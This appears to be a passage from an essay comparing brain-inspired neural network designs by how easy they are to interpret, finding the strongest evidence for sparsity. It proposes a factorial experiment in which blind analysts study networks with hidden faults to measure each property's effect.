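The table lists the property that most plausibly explains any advantage. Only the weight-sparse transformers have a direct comparison of circuit sizes at equal performance.

| Model | Copied from the brain | Size and task | Performance | Evidence of understanding | What probably helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaun | Layout, spikes | 2.5 million neurons; eight tasks | Below ordinary networks on digits | Designers chose most functions | Assigned functions |
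| Worm-inspired controller | Wiring pattern | 19 neurons plus image layers; steering | Better than larger networks, according to its developers | Developers' own inspection | Small size |
| Brain-inspired modular training | Short connections | Small networks; simple tasks | Mostly untested on hard tasks | Visible modules | Sparsity, some modularity |
| TopoNets and TopoLM | Similar neurons close together | Up to 125 million parameters or more; images, text | TopoNets beat earlier brain-like layouts | Clusters, but no explained computation | Little so far |
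| Spiking networks | Spikes | Up to 216 million parameters in SpikeGPT; text | Can match ordinary networks after conversion | None from spikes alone | Nothing clear |
| Dragon Hatchling | Hebbian synapses, sparse activity | 10 million to 1 billion parameters; text | Similar to GPT-2-type transformers | A few labelled synapses | Perhaps sparse activity |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | Fast and slow modules | 27 million parameters; puzzles | No better than similar networks without a hierarchy | One explanation led to a repair, but did not use the hierarchy | Separate states, slightly |
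| Weight-sparse transformers | Nothing deliberately | Up to tens of millions of non-zero weights; code | Same ability costs 100 to 1,000 times more computation | Circuits 16 times smaller; a successful prediction | Sparsity |

The best evidence is for sparsity, which makes models easier to explain in a different way from making them smaller. Gao and colleagues found that with a fixed number of non-zero weights, a larger model was both more capable and easier to interpret.

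The brain is also sparse, far more so than any of these models, but it is still very hard to explain. Resembling the brain is therefore not necessarily what makes a sparse model easier to explain. Kosowski and colleagues give figures of about 80 billion neurons and over 100 trillion synapses for the human brain, so very roughly one in 60 million possible connections exists. Sparsity reduces the number of connections a person has to follow, but 100 trillion are too many to follow, however they are arranged.

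### An experiment to separate the properties

To find out which properties matter, researchers would have to vary each one separately while keeping the task and accuracy the same. They could train networks to classify scans and hide a fault in some of the networks, such as responding to a mark in the corner of the scan.

| Property | First version | Second version | Held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
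| Small size | Few non-zero weights | Many non-zero weights | Share of weights that are not zero |
| Sparsity | Few of the possible connections | All possible connections | Number of non-zero weights |
| Modularity | Connections mostly within groups | Connections spread evenly | Number of connections |
| Assigned functions | Training makes chosen neurons represent named quantities | No such requirement | Groups and connections |
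| Biological fidelity | Spiking neurons | ReLU neurons | Weights |

People who had not built the networks would then study them for a fixed time, without knowing which version they had. They would try to predict the labels for new scans and find the hidden fault. A comparison group would see only examples of inputs and outputs. The difference between the two groups' scores would measure how much looking inside the network helped. A high score alone might mean only that the answers were easy to guess.

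Researchers should test the properties in combination, because one may help only when another is present. Suppose looking inside a network improves predictions by 5 percentage points if it has neither sparsity nor assigned functions, 15 if it has only sparsity, 10 if it has only assigned functions, and 40 if it has both. Sparsity would then add 10 points without assigned functions and 30 with them, so an experiment that added only sparsity to an ordinary network would miss most of the benefit sparsity can provide.

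Five properties with two versions each give $2^5 = 32$ designs. Analyzing three circuits in each of three networks per design, at a day per circuit, would take 288 working days. A carefully chosen half of the designs would take 144 days and still be enough to measure the effect of each property and each pair of properties, provided that combinations of three or more add little.

Even this experiment would not test whether people could understand the brain's own method, because none of the networks would use it. To test that, researchers would need a task for which scientists already know much of the brain's method, such as motion detection in flies. They could build one network that uses the fly's method and train another of the same size and accuracy without that restriction, then ask outsiders to explain both.
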